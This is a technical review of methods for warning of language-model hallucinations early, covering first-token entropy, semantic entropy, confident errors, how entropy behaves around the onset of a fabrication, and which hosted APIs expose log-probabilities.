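# Early warning of hallucinations in language models: entropy and attribution signals before and during generation

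## What counts as a fabricated output, and when is a warning early?

A language model is a program that continues a prompt piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Its replies are usually fluent, but some fluent statements are false or unsupported by the model's sources. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, and a plainer word for them is fabrications.

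In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Nothing in the wording of any single reply shows that it is wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of fabrication in how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words, in whether anyone can trace a claim to a source, and in the numbers the model computes internally. These signs are most useful when they appear before the model produces the false words.

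### How a reply comes about

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For instance, "DEEPSEEK" may become D/EEP/SEE/K. Each token is converted to a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model updates each token's vector using the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The pass over the whole prompt is called prefill, and the model produces no output during it.

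When prefill ends, the model converts the final hidden state of the last prompt token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into a probability distribution. This first distribution exists before the reply has any tokens. The software then picks a token from it, usually with some randomness, and appends that token to the text. The model processes the new token in the same way to produce the next distribution, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete.

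Token entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and the result is zero when one token has all the probability. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the formula with a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates. With natural logarithms, an open question and a nearly settled one come out like this:

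- "raise" 0.6, "cut" 0.3, "hold" 0.1: H ≈ 0.90
- "raise" 0.9, "cut" 0.05, "hold" 0.05: H ≈ 0.39

The formula treats tokens as unrelated symbols, even when they mean the same thing. If the model splits the 0.6 evenly between "raise" and "hike", H rises from 0.90 to 1.31, although the forecast has not changed. A high value may mark a point where the argument could go in different directions, but *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for reading models' outputs side by side, points out that it may equally mark a grammatical choice, a habitual hedge or a choice between near-synonyms.

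Semantic entropy avoids the problem of synonyms by sampling several complete answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and applying the same formula to the groups' shares. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, four of five answers say that a bank's profit rose and one denies it, so H is about 0.50. This method requires generating several full answers instead of examining one distribution.

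### Guesses, inherited errors and departures from the source

The birthday answers are plausible guesses that the model writes because it lacks the fact. Kalai and colleagues offer a statistical argument for why training doesn't eliminate such guesses. A language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than some threshold probability. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The classifier does well where facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, but birthdays follow none, so nothing in the training text helps with a birthday it does not contain. As a result, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has had only that training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

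The floor applies to base models, the product of the first stage of training, and it assumes they are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements a model gives a 70% probability, for example, should be true. A model could escape the floor by answering "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list. Later training could encourage this, but the usual tests favor guessing because right-or-wrong marking gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit at most.

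This explains a rate, but it does not identify which answers are guesses, as a warning must. If a model's probabilities stayed calibrated, a guess among many dates would produce a spread-out distribution, and entropy would be the natural signal to check. But Kalai and colleagues also note that later training can spoil the calibration, and nearly all the models people use have gone through it.

Other fabrications come from training text, which contains misconceptions and conspiracy theories that a model can repeat while assigning high probability to the wrong words. Pesaranghader and Li write that entropy measures "fail completely" on such high-confidence errors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) makes a slightly milder claim, that token probabilities can miss errors a model makes consistently and confidently, while disagreement among sampled answers exposes some errors that the probabilities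 miss. Sampling does not help, though, when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes an auditing tool that colours each token by its probability so that non-specialists can see when a model is "guessing". The tool would colour a falsehood repeated from training text dark green, for very high confidence, if its tokens had probabilities of 0.8 or above.

Pesaranghader and Li propose to fill this gap with expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy over groups of answers. This measure can show that a model is overconfident in general, but it cannot flag a particular answer while the model is writing it, because it requires answers that have already been checked for accuracy.

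A model can also depart from the text it was given. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the prompt contained everything it needed. A summary that reports a figure missing from the supplied document fails in the same way. These outputs are judged against the supplied text, so a summary that silently corrects a mistake in its source is unsupported even though it is true. Such failures are easier to detect because the source is available for comparison.

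The second signal is an attribution void, a claim for which a tracing method finds no adequate source in the prompt, the supplied documents, the model's stored knowledge or its training data. The phrase is not an established technical term, and section 4 tests its possible readings. One reading is circular. Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative definition of hallucination as output "not grounded in the training data (or prompt)". Under that definition, a void is automatically a fabrication, so it cannot also be evidence of one. Inherited errors raise a different problem. A popular misconception has a source, so it leaves no void in the training data. It can also have low entropy, and then neither signal detects it.

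### Four moments for a warning

The natural reference point for "early" is the onset, the first token of the fabricated span. Lead time is the number of tokens, or the time, from a warning to the onset, and it is negative if the warning comes after the onset. When Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the title of Kalai's dissertation, it gave the wrong year, 2002, and then the wrong title, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". A warning just before the title would have been early for the title but late for the year.

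The earliest point for a warning is the end of prefill, when the model has computed the hidden states for the whole prompt and the first next-token distribution, and the user has seen nothing. The system can still look for a source, ask a question or decline. The next point is the first token that carries the content of the answer. If the reply opens with "Paris", the two points coincide, because the distribution for the first token is ready when prefill ends. If the reply opens with "The capital of France is", "Paris" comes five tokens later, and the entropy at "The" reflects little more than a choice of phrasing. First-token entropy therefore means the entropy at "Paris" in both replies.

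A monitor that tracks the model's next-token distributions during generation can also warn at or just before the onset of a fabrication, even deep in a long answer. Other checks, normally including semantic entropy, run only after the full answer has been generated. Their lead time is negative, but the warning can still reach the user in time if the system holds the answer back until the check finishes.

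This timetable does not hold for models that reason before answering. They write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, so the distribution at the end of prefill is over the first token of the reasoning, and the answer token may be thousands of tokens away. DeepSeek-R1, for example, spells out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter before correctly counting one D. By the time such a model reaches its answer, the reasoning may already have determined it, in which case low entropy would show only that the answer fits the preceding text.

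*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) provides a hint of such an effect. Ten models judged whether claims were faithful to a source document and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Asking for free-form reasoning first made the scores significantly less spread out in eight of the ten. The study measured stated confidence, so the result applies to token probabilities only by analogy.

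The same measures describe how well a warning works, whenever it comes. The hit rate is the share of fabrications that the warning flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are fabrications, and the base rate is the share of all answers that are fabrications. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random fabrication gets a higher warning score than a random sound answer, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Unlike AUROC, precision depends on the base rate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms where fabrications are rare.

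### What the main hosted models expose

Semantic entropy and comparison with supplied documents require only text. Token entropy requires the model's probabilities. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict fabrication from hidden states, so they require access to the model's internals. Tracing a claim to the training data requires that data as well.

Most people use the strongest models through an API, which lets their software call a model on the vendor's machines. The model's hidden states stay on those machines. Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the chosen token and its most likely alternatives. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, found that commercial APIs often return at most twenty alternatives.

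The cut-off matters most when the distribution is wide, which is when a warning should sound. Suppose five visible tokens have probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The API returns the same output whether six or a thousand further tokens share the missing 0.3 equally, but the missing part adds 0.90 to the entropy in the first case and 2.43 in the second.

Vendors have been withdrawing even this. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Google's Gemini models in July 2025, saying the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Google released Gemini 3.0 Pro without them that November. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*) and was told that the models were working as intended.

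OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, says log-probabilities are unavailable for that model. For the rest of the GPT-6 family, *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request for log-probabilities unless reasoning is off, and GPT-6.1 Sol has no setting to turn it off. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores the request and always leaves the field empty, according to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page.

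| Hosted models | Token probabilities | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | up to 20 alternatives | Hsiao |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | up to 5, in some configurations | Hsiao |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | at most with reasoning off | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none | OpenAI, OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | up to 20 alternatives | Hsiao |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | none | Hsiao |
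| Claude, all models | none | Hsiao, Anthropic |
| Kimi and GLM, hosted by Cloudflare | up to 20 alternatives | *Echoes within the Reasoning* |

Reasoning has become the normal mode. It is on by default in the Claude 5 models, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list four thinking levels, the lowest being "low", for Gemini 4 Neon, which was released in November 2026. With the GPT-6 models, a developer who wants token probabilities has to give up reasoning.

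Customers of the other hosted models have to work from text. They can repeat a request and measure how much the answers disagree, but Pesaranghader and Li warn that the result depends on the sampling temperature, which controls randomness. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor recent Claude models let the customer lower it. Customers can also run the answer through a second, open model and compute the entropy there, but this measures the second model's uncertainty about text that another model generated. A third option is to train a separate model to judge the answers. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) built one that estimates in a single pass whether a response is correct, and a version with 0.8 billion parameters matched the AUROC of their largest. It scores responses, so its estimate comes only after the answer has been generated.

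Reading a model's probabilities and hidden states in full requires running the model, so experiments on the earliest warnings rely on open-weight models, whose parameters are downloadable. Applying the results to closed frontier models requires extrapolation.

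## What does the entropy of the first answer token reveal?

A model that has no stored fact to draw on should spread its probability over several possible answers, which should raise the entropy of the first answer token. Measuring this entropy takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the token's probability distribution. On short trivia questions, first-token entropy separates right answers from fabrications about as well as methods that generate eleven answers instead of one. But it misses errors that the model makes with high confidence, and among the open models that researchers have measured, these errors tend to be more common in the larger ones.

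### A score from one distribution

Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, a workshop paper from 2026, turn first-token entropy into a score that they call first-token confidence. The model writes its answer greedily, which means that the software always picks the most probable token. A script then skips any leading spaces, punctuation and stock openings such as "Answer:", and stops at the first token that remains. It takes the K largest probabilities at that position, rescales them so that they add up to 1, and computes their entropy H. The score is

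φ = 1 − H / log K

Log K is the largest entropy that K tokens can have, so φ is 0 when all K tokens are equally probable and 1 when one token has all the probability. Gabriel and Wang use K = 100, but K = 4 is enough to show the arithmetic:

- 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02: H ≈ 0.43, log K ≈ 1.39, φ ≈ 0.69
- 0.30, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20: H ≈ 1.37, log K ≈ 1.39, φ ≈ 0.01

The scale of the scores depends on K. If the same four probabilities are the largest in a list of 100 and the rest are negligible, the scores become 0.91 and 0.70. A threshold tuned for one value of K therefore can't be reused for another.

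The formula for φ doesn't depend on later tokens, so a system could compute it before showing the user anything, although Gabriel and Wang scored finished answers. The rule for finding the answer token is crude. If the reply opens with "The capital of France is", the script selects "The". Gabriel and Wang guard against this by instructing the model to answer in as few words as possible, without explanations.

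### One answer against eleven

Gabriel and Wang drew 1,000 questions from each of two trivia collections, PopQA and TriviaQA. They put the questions to instruction-tuned versions of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models had no documents to consult. A larger Qwen model marked the answers right or wrong, which may have favored the smaller Qwen.

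The rival methods needed more work. Gabriel and Wang sampled ten further answers to each question and measured what share of them agreed with the greedy answer, either in wording or in meaning. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The AUROC values, averaged over the three models, were:

| Signal | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
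| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in full wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Agreement in first word | 11 | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

The first-token score performed best in five of the six pairings of model and dataset. Its lead over the sampling method, which measures agreement in meaning, was statistically significant in only three, so Gabriel and Wang describe it as matching that method rather than beating it. Its results for individual pairings ranged from 0.727 for Mistral on TriviaQA to 0.895 for Qwen on PopQA. The signal was weaker on TriviaQA, where the models answered 59% of questions correctly, than on PopQA, where they answered 24% correctly. A product that people rely on would need to be more accurate than the models were on either dataset.

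The first-token distribution can provide much the same information as ten extra answers because those answers are sampled from it. If the model gives one name a probability of 0.6 at the first token, about six in ten samples will begin with that name, or more when the sampling temperature is low. Counting them gives a noisy estimate of a probability that is already available. Consistent with this, the two signals had a mean correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021.

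For short answers, much of the decision seems to be made at the first token. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, repeatedly sampled answers to 61 prompts from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. For 27 of the prompts, factual and fabricated answers diverged at the first generated token. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, compared the first token with the whole answer in a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The log-probability of the first token alone had an AUROC of 0.812, and averaging over all the tokens of the answer did not improve on this (0.806).

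### What semantic entropy buys for its cost

Semantic entropy, which section 1 outlined, is the best-known of the sampling methods. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it as follows:

1. They sample ten answers to the same question, changing only the random seed.
2. They sort the answers into groups. A second language model judges whether a new answer implies the first answer in an existing group and whether that answer implies the new one, given the question. If both hold, the new answer joins the group, and if no group fits, it starts its own.
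3. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, after correcting for length so that long answers do not count as improbable, and rescale the totals to sum to 1.
4. They apply the entropy formula to the groups' totals.

Counting the answers in each group can replace the third step when a model's probabilities are unavailable, and this worked about as well. Pesaranghader and Li describe another shortcut, which converts each answer into a vector and groups the vectors that lie close together.

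In one example, Farquhar and colleagues asked a model what the drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, the correct protein variant, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If six of ten samples named G12C and four named G12D, semantic entropy would be about 0.67. If all ten named the same variant, even in different words, the entropy would be zero.

The original results are now dated, since the open models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and an early Mistral. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy computed over the whole token sequence.

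This gap of 0.10 does not contradict Gabriel and Wang. The answers in the 2024 experiments were full sentences with a mean length of 96 characters, which can be worded in many ways, and the weaker method used every token. Gabriel and Wang asked for answers of a few words and measured entropy only at the first token. The sampling method they compared it with was also simpler than semantic entropy, because it measured only the share of samples that agreed with the greedy answer and not how the others were distributed. Neither paper compares first-token entropy with full semantic entropy on sentence-length answers, where the extra computation would be most likely to be worthwhile.

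The sotorasib case shows one benefit of the extra computation. Both answers begin with "KRAS", so a model could give that opening nearly all the probability and then divide the probability between "C" and "D" at the end. First-token entropy would be close to zero, while semantic entropy would detect the disagreement.

### Confident errors

Neither method catches the confident, repeated errors described in section 1. Farquhar and colleagues exclude these errors by definition, because they target only "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed could change them. Gabriel and Wang also warn against expecting their score to catch falsehoods to which the model gives high probability.

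How much this matters depends on how many errors are of this kind. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, a paper from MIT, the University of Texas at Austin and the technology company Cognizant, counted them. They put 1,500 TriviaQA questions to instruction-tuned models of various sizes and recorded how many wrong answers had an entropy below 0.1, which is close to certainty. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the last column multiplies out to:

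| Parameters | Wrong answers | Share with entropy below 0.1 | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1,234 | 0.3% | about 4 |
| 1.5 billion | 947 | 2.0% | about 19 |
| 3 billion | 897 | 5.5% | about 49 |
| 7 billion | 675 | 7.1% | about 48 |
| 14 billion | 480 | 21.2% | about 102 |

The largest model made well under half as many errors as the smallest, but about 25 times as many errors that entropy could not have caught. Such errors made up 27.1% of the largest model's wrong answers on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google.

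Liang and colleagues trace the pattern to the scores that a model assigns to tokens before turning them into probabilities. If the top token leads the runner-up by a gap of Δ, it is e^Δ times as probable. In these models an entropy below 0.1 takes a gap of about 5, which makes the top token roughly 150 times as probable as the next. Among wrong answers, the gaps follow something close to an exponential distribution, so the share of wrong answers beyond the cut-off is about

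C = exp(−Δ\* / Δ̄)

where Δ\* is the cut-off and Δ̄ is the mean gap on wrong answers. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the mean gap is 0.86 and the formula gives 0.2%. In the 14-billion model, it is 3.01 and the formula gives 21%. Both are near the measured shares. The training of larger models widens the gaps, and it widens them on questions that the model cannot answer as well as on those that it can.

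Models of similar size can differ widely in their share of confident errors. These made up 20.2% of the wrong TriviaQA answers from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, but only 2.5% of those from a Falcon model of about the same size. The count also covers only models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and only answers given without reasoning. The trend is a reason to measure confident errors in a large model before trusting its entropy, but the formula cannot predict their share for a model whose gaps nobody has measured.

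### The price of catching every error

A system could try to catch confident errors by setting a very strict threshold. Liang and colleagues tested the drawbacks of this, first in an artificial setting where they knew exactly which facts the model had stored. They invented 1,600 identifiers, gave each a five-digit code, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the pairs. They then asked the model for the codes of 200 identifiers it had learned and 100 it had never seen. It recalled all 200 learned codes correctly and invented a code for every unseen identifier.

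Entropy at the first digit separated the 100 inventions from the 200 correct recalls with an AUROC of 0.981. But a threshold low enough to flag every invention would also have rejected 199 of the correct recalls (99.5%), because the most confident invention had an entropy no higher than theirs. About 13% of the inventions had entropies near zero.

The 99.5% figure applies only to a system that must catch every fabrication, where a single very confident one can set the threshold for all the rest. A system that could miss some fabrications would reject far fewer good answers, as the high AUROC implies. Still, the experiment shows that a high AUROC does not protect against the worst errors.

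In the second test, which used ordinary knowledge, entropy separated right answers from wrong ones poorly even on average. Liang and colleagues asked the same model, without the extra training, 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents, and it got 149 right and 47 wrong. The mean entropy was 2.16 for right answers and 2.56 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was only 0.622. Catching all 47 errors would have meant rejecting 133 of the 149 correct answers.

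This result is much worse than Gabriel and Wang's, although the questions are similar. The form of the prompts may explain part of the difference. Some of Liang and colleagues' queries were unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", which a model can continue in several sensible ways. Gabriel and Wang told their models to answer in as few words as possible. If the prompt matters this much, an AUROC measured with one style of question is weak evidence of the AUROC with another.

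Liang and colleagues propose replacing entropy with the distance between a query's hidden state and the nearest hidden state that the model produces for a fact it gets right. On the 196 questions, this distance had a perfect AUROC of 1.000. But they had built the reference points from the 149 questions that the model answered correctly, so every correct answer was compared with a set that included a reference point made from the same fact. When they used only capitals as reference points and tested on languages and continents, the AUROC fell to 0.849. On languages alone it was 0.171, far worse than guessing. Section 5 covers classifiers that use hidden states without depending on a list of such facts.

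### A right answer split over several spellings

Splitting an answer's probability between synonyms raises the entropy, as section 1 showed, but it can also make greedy decoding choose a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer can begin with any of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.20. A wrong answer can begin with only one token, which has a probability of 0.35, and an unrelated token has the remaining 0.05. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.60, but greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, which begins the wrong answer.

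Now suppose that the three correct openings have probability 0.30 each and a wrong token has 0.10. The model answers correctly, with 90% of the probability on correct openings. With K = 100 and negligible probability elsewhere, the first-token confidence is 0.71, nearly the same as the 0.68 in the first case, where the model's answer is wrong.

Yeom and colleagues found a real example in a question whose answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave the highest probability, 0.312, to "Mos", the start of a wrong answer. It gave "Saint" 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115.

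To find out how often something like this happens, they asked each of nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models (0.8 to 72 billion parameters) 3,000 short questions. For each question, they added up the probabilities of every token that begins a spelling of an accepted answer. They counted a commitment failure when this total was at least 0.2 but the final answer was wrong. Such failures made up 16% of the wrong answers in the smallest models, 41% in the largest Qwen and 47% in the largest Llama.

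The paper's subtitle, "Larger LLMs Misfire Despite Knowing the Answer", slightly overstates what its figures show. In about four-fifths of the commitment failures, the model's first token could have begun a correct answer, and the reply went wrong later. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model that should say "Adam Smith" but says "Adam Levine". A probability of 0.2 on "Adam" is weak evidence that the model knew the answer was Adam Smith, and they concede that their measure cannot show whether it did. The stricter cases, in which the first token itself belonged to a wrong answer, made up between 2.9% and 10.2% of all wrong answers.

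Some of the other cases may not be errors. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, 77% and 83% of the replies that went wrong later had matched an accepted answer for at least two tokens. Yeom and colleagues marked a reply wrong if it failed a text match against a list of accepted answers, so a correct answer in an unlisted form would count as a fabrication. They do not report how often that happened.

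The split between spellings is mainly a problem in small models and base models. Among the stricter failures in the largest instruction-tuned models, one spelling typically held 99% or more of the correct answer's probability, and the correct answer lost because a single wrong token was more probable. The mean probability of that wrong token rose with size in the instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama, but stayed at about 0.30 in base models. Instruction tuning seems to make larger models put more probability on a single token, whether that token is right or wrong.

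This also limits how much a simple repair can help. When Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of the spellings before choosing the first token, they corrected 5.7% and 6.7% of the stricter failures in the two largest base models, but only 2.4% and 1.8% in their instruction-tuned counterparts.

These stricter failures differ from the confident errors that Liang and colleagues counted. When the correct answer holds at least 0.2 of the probability, the wrong token can have at most 0.8, so the entropy is at least 0.50, which a warning system can detect. Replies that share their opening with a correct answer are harder to detect, because a model can be nearly certain of "Adam" and still give the wrong surname. In the largest models, replies that matched an accepted answer for two tokens had an average entropy of only 0.05 to 0.10 at the second token, so looking one token further would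 not have helped.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) provides further evidence that the first token does not determine the whole answer. On PopQA questions where the correct first token was not the model's top choice, that token was often still detectable in the middle layers. Ruscio and Thompson then raised its final score to a level typical of the model's successes. In most of the models, this made the correct token the top choice in the majority of cases, but most of the full answers remained wrong.

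Token probabilities may become a worse signal as models grow, but this is less certain. In Yeom and colleagues' data, the AUROC of token probabilities was 0.832 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.705 for the 72-billion one. Among the Llama models, it fell from 0.776 at 3 billion parameters to 0.719 at 70 billion. However, the trend is not smooth, and the largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the smaller ones.

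### Uncertainty about wording

High entropy does not necessarily mean that a model lacks the answer, even when only one answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants. The sampled replies opened with "All the above", "The refineries" and "These are", and all of them went on to name the industrial sector. A measure based on the first token would count three different openings, even though the replies agreed on the sector.

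A question with many right answers can also raise the entropy of the first token. Asked to name a river in France, a model may divide its probability among the Loire, the Seine and the Rhône, all of which are correct. Semantic entropy does not help here, because the three names differ in meaning. Both token entropy and semantic entropy measure how many answers the model might give, which indicates what it knows only if the question has a single answer.

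Grouping answers by meaning also introduces errors. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some replies gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The grouping step treated these as different answers, so semantic entropy flagged a correct reply as a fabrication, while ordinary entropy did not.

### Where the signal is usable

First-token entropy is therefore a reasonable warning for short factual questions that have one right answer and that the model answers from memory. Gabriel and Wang tested it only on such questions, and they caution that the result may not carry over to long texts, answers based on retrieved documents, or other languages (see section 8). The caution about documents has some support from Liang and colleagues, who also gave their model prompts containing a code that contradicted the one it had learned. Accuracy fell to 32%,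 but the mean entropy at the first digit was only 0.11, compared with 0.38 for identifiers the model had never seen.

The system must also know which token carries the answer. Instructions and examples can arrange this. Ruscio and Thompson placed three sample questions with answers before each prompt, and in their eight main models at least 96% of the fully correct replies then began with the answer itself. Without the samples, base models often began with some other word. Yeom and colleagues' results suggest what happens when the answer comes later. Three of their Qwen base models tended to open with a line break, and for these models the AUROC of token probabilities was about 0.3, which is worse than guessing. (They also answered 3% of the questions or fewer correctly, so the figure rests on few right answers.)

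A longer reply may contain many such tokens, one for each claim. Yeom and colleagues looked at 500 full-sentence answers but reported the results inconsistently. In the main text, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.77 at the decisive token of fabricated answers, while in the appendix it had essentially none. Farquhar and colleagues handle long texts by splitting them into claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and sampling three new answers to every question. On 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people, this method did better than simply asking the model whether each claim was true, but it can run only after the text exists. Section 3 covers whether entropy gives any earlier sign inside a long answer.

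Finally, the system needs more token probabilities than most vendors provide. Gabriel and Wang use the top 100 tokens, whereas the hosted models that return any probabilities usually stop at 20 or 5. This difference can change the score considerably. If a model gives one name a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among 99 others, its first-token confidence is 0.35 with K = 100. With K = 20, the calculation drops 80 of the alternatives, rescales the remaining probabilities, and returns 0.69. Gabriel and Wang did not test other values of K, so anyone who applies the score to a hosted model has to measure its accuracy again.

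## Does entropy rise before a fabrication or only when it begins?

In long answers, entropy jumps at the first fabricated token and falls back almost at once. The main measurements do not show entropy climbing for several tokens beforehand, which would give a system time to stop or look something up. The jump is also hard to interpret, because most studies compare it with ordinary tokens instead of with correct statements of the same kind.

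### Lining answers up at the onset

Fabrications begin at different points in different answers, so averaging entropy by position in the answer would blur any pattern. Onset alignment avoids this by counting positions from the first fabricated token, which annotators or a checking program mark in each answer. That token is at position 0, the one before it at −1 and the one after it at +1. Researchers then average the entropy at each position across all the answers. If entropy gives advance warning, the average should already be rising at −5 or −3. Otherwise, it should stay flat up to −1 and jump at 0.

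An entropy jump at position 0 may still come early enough to act on. This entropy is calculated from the probabilities the software uses to pick the first fabricated token, so a monitor could read it and hold that token back. But the lead time is zero tokens, so a slow check would require pausing generation.

The method depends on exact onset labels. If entropy spikes by 2 at the true onset in each of four answers, but one label is a token late and another is two tokens late, the averaged curve rises by 0.5 at positions −2 and −1 and by 1.0 at position 0. This looks like a gradual climb, although none of the four answers contains one.

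Where a fabrication begins also depends partly on how annotators mark it. In "She was born in Lyon in 1952", where only the year is wrong, one annotator may mark "1952" and another the whole claim, starting at "She". An entropy spike at "She" would come six words before the onset marked by the first annotator, but at the onset marked by the second.

### A jump about one token wide

Snel and Oh (2025) present evidence in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* that the first fabricated token in a span differs from the rest. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and data descriptions that models wrote from supplied documents, with the unsupported spans marked. They recomputed the probabilities behind every token for four open models, one from Mistral and three from the Llama 2 family, then tested how well entropy separates fabricated tokens from sound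 ones at each position within a span.

For the first token of a fabricated span, the AUROC was close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens it was only slightly above 0.5 with every probability-based measure used. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so most fabricated tokens were nearly undetectable with these measures. The first-token result also varied widely between responses.

Snel and Oh examined tokens before the first fabricated span, but they counted positions from the start of the response, not backward from the onset of the span. Their results therefore cannot show whether entropy rises as the onset approaches.

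In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) aligned answers by where the fabrication began, using 1,136 RAGTruth spans of at least three tokens. Itkin measured entropy by running TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on finished answers that other models had written. Entropy rose from 1.18 before the fabrication to 1.66 at its start, which shows that the text became harder for an outside model to predict. TinyLlama's entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.551 for detecting fabricated tokens.

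Itkin also compared fabricated and sound answers to the same query. The entropy gap between them was 0.295 when two different models had written the answers, but 0.090 when the same model had written both. Much of the larger gap may therefore reflect differences in writing style.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measures the entropy of the model writing the answer. Four Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, and a Claude model with web search split each answer into claims and marked them as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti defined the onset of fabrication as the first token of the first unsupported claim.

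| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Mean entropy, five tokens before onset | Entropy at onset | Level after the spike | Half-life (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.01 | 2.68 | 1.46 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.47 | 1.48 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| 4 billion | 0.42 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.7 |
| 8 billion | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 |

The half-life is the number of tokens it takes for entropy's excess over its later level to halve. In the largest of these models, entropy at the onset is 0.76 above that level, and a half-life of 0.2 tokens would leave an excess of about 0.02 one token later. Since text comes in whole tokens, a half-life this short means that the spike is about one token wide.

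Chakrabarti averages entropy over the five tokens before the onset, which could hide a small rise at the last token. But in all four models this average is lower than the level where entropy settles after the spike, so it gives no sign of a build-up.

A similar pattern appears when a model reasons about pictures. In *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,228 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that accepts images, 763 with fabrications and 465 correct. They measured the change in entropy from each token to the next, up to 20 tokens on either side of the fabrication's onset. Entropy rose by an average of 0.245 at the onset, then dropped sharply at the next token. The average change at the control positions in correct answers was 0.012. They describe the differences before the onset as "substantially smaller", which again suggests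 that entropy rises suddenly when the fabrication begins rather than gradually beforehand.

### Correct names and dates raise entropy too

The jump in entropy is a useful warning only if correct statements do not produce the same jump. Yeom and colleagues traced the entropy through an answer from a Qwen model and found that it was near zero at most tokens and spiked at a few. Such spikes are likely at the start of a name, a date or a new clause, where both true and fabricated details often begin.

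Comparing fabricated tokens with all sound tokens can overstate how well entropy detects fabrication. Suppose that 10% of the sound tokens in a text begin a name or a date and have an entropy of 1.5, while the other 90% have an entropy of 0.1. Suppose also that every fabricated span begins with a name or a date, and that its first token has an entropy of 1.5. Entropy then can't distinguish true names and dates from fabricated ones. Yet the AUROC for first fabricated tokens against all sound tokens is 0.95, because most sound tokens do not begin a name or a date.

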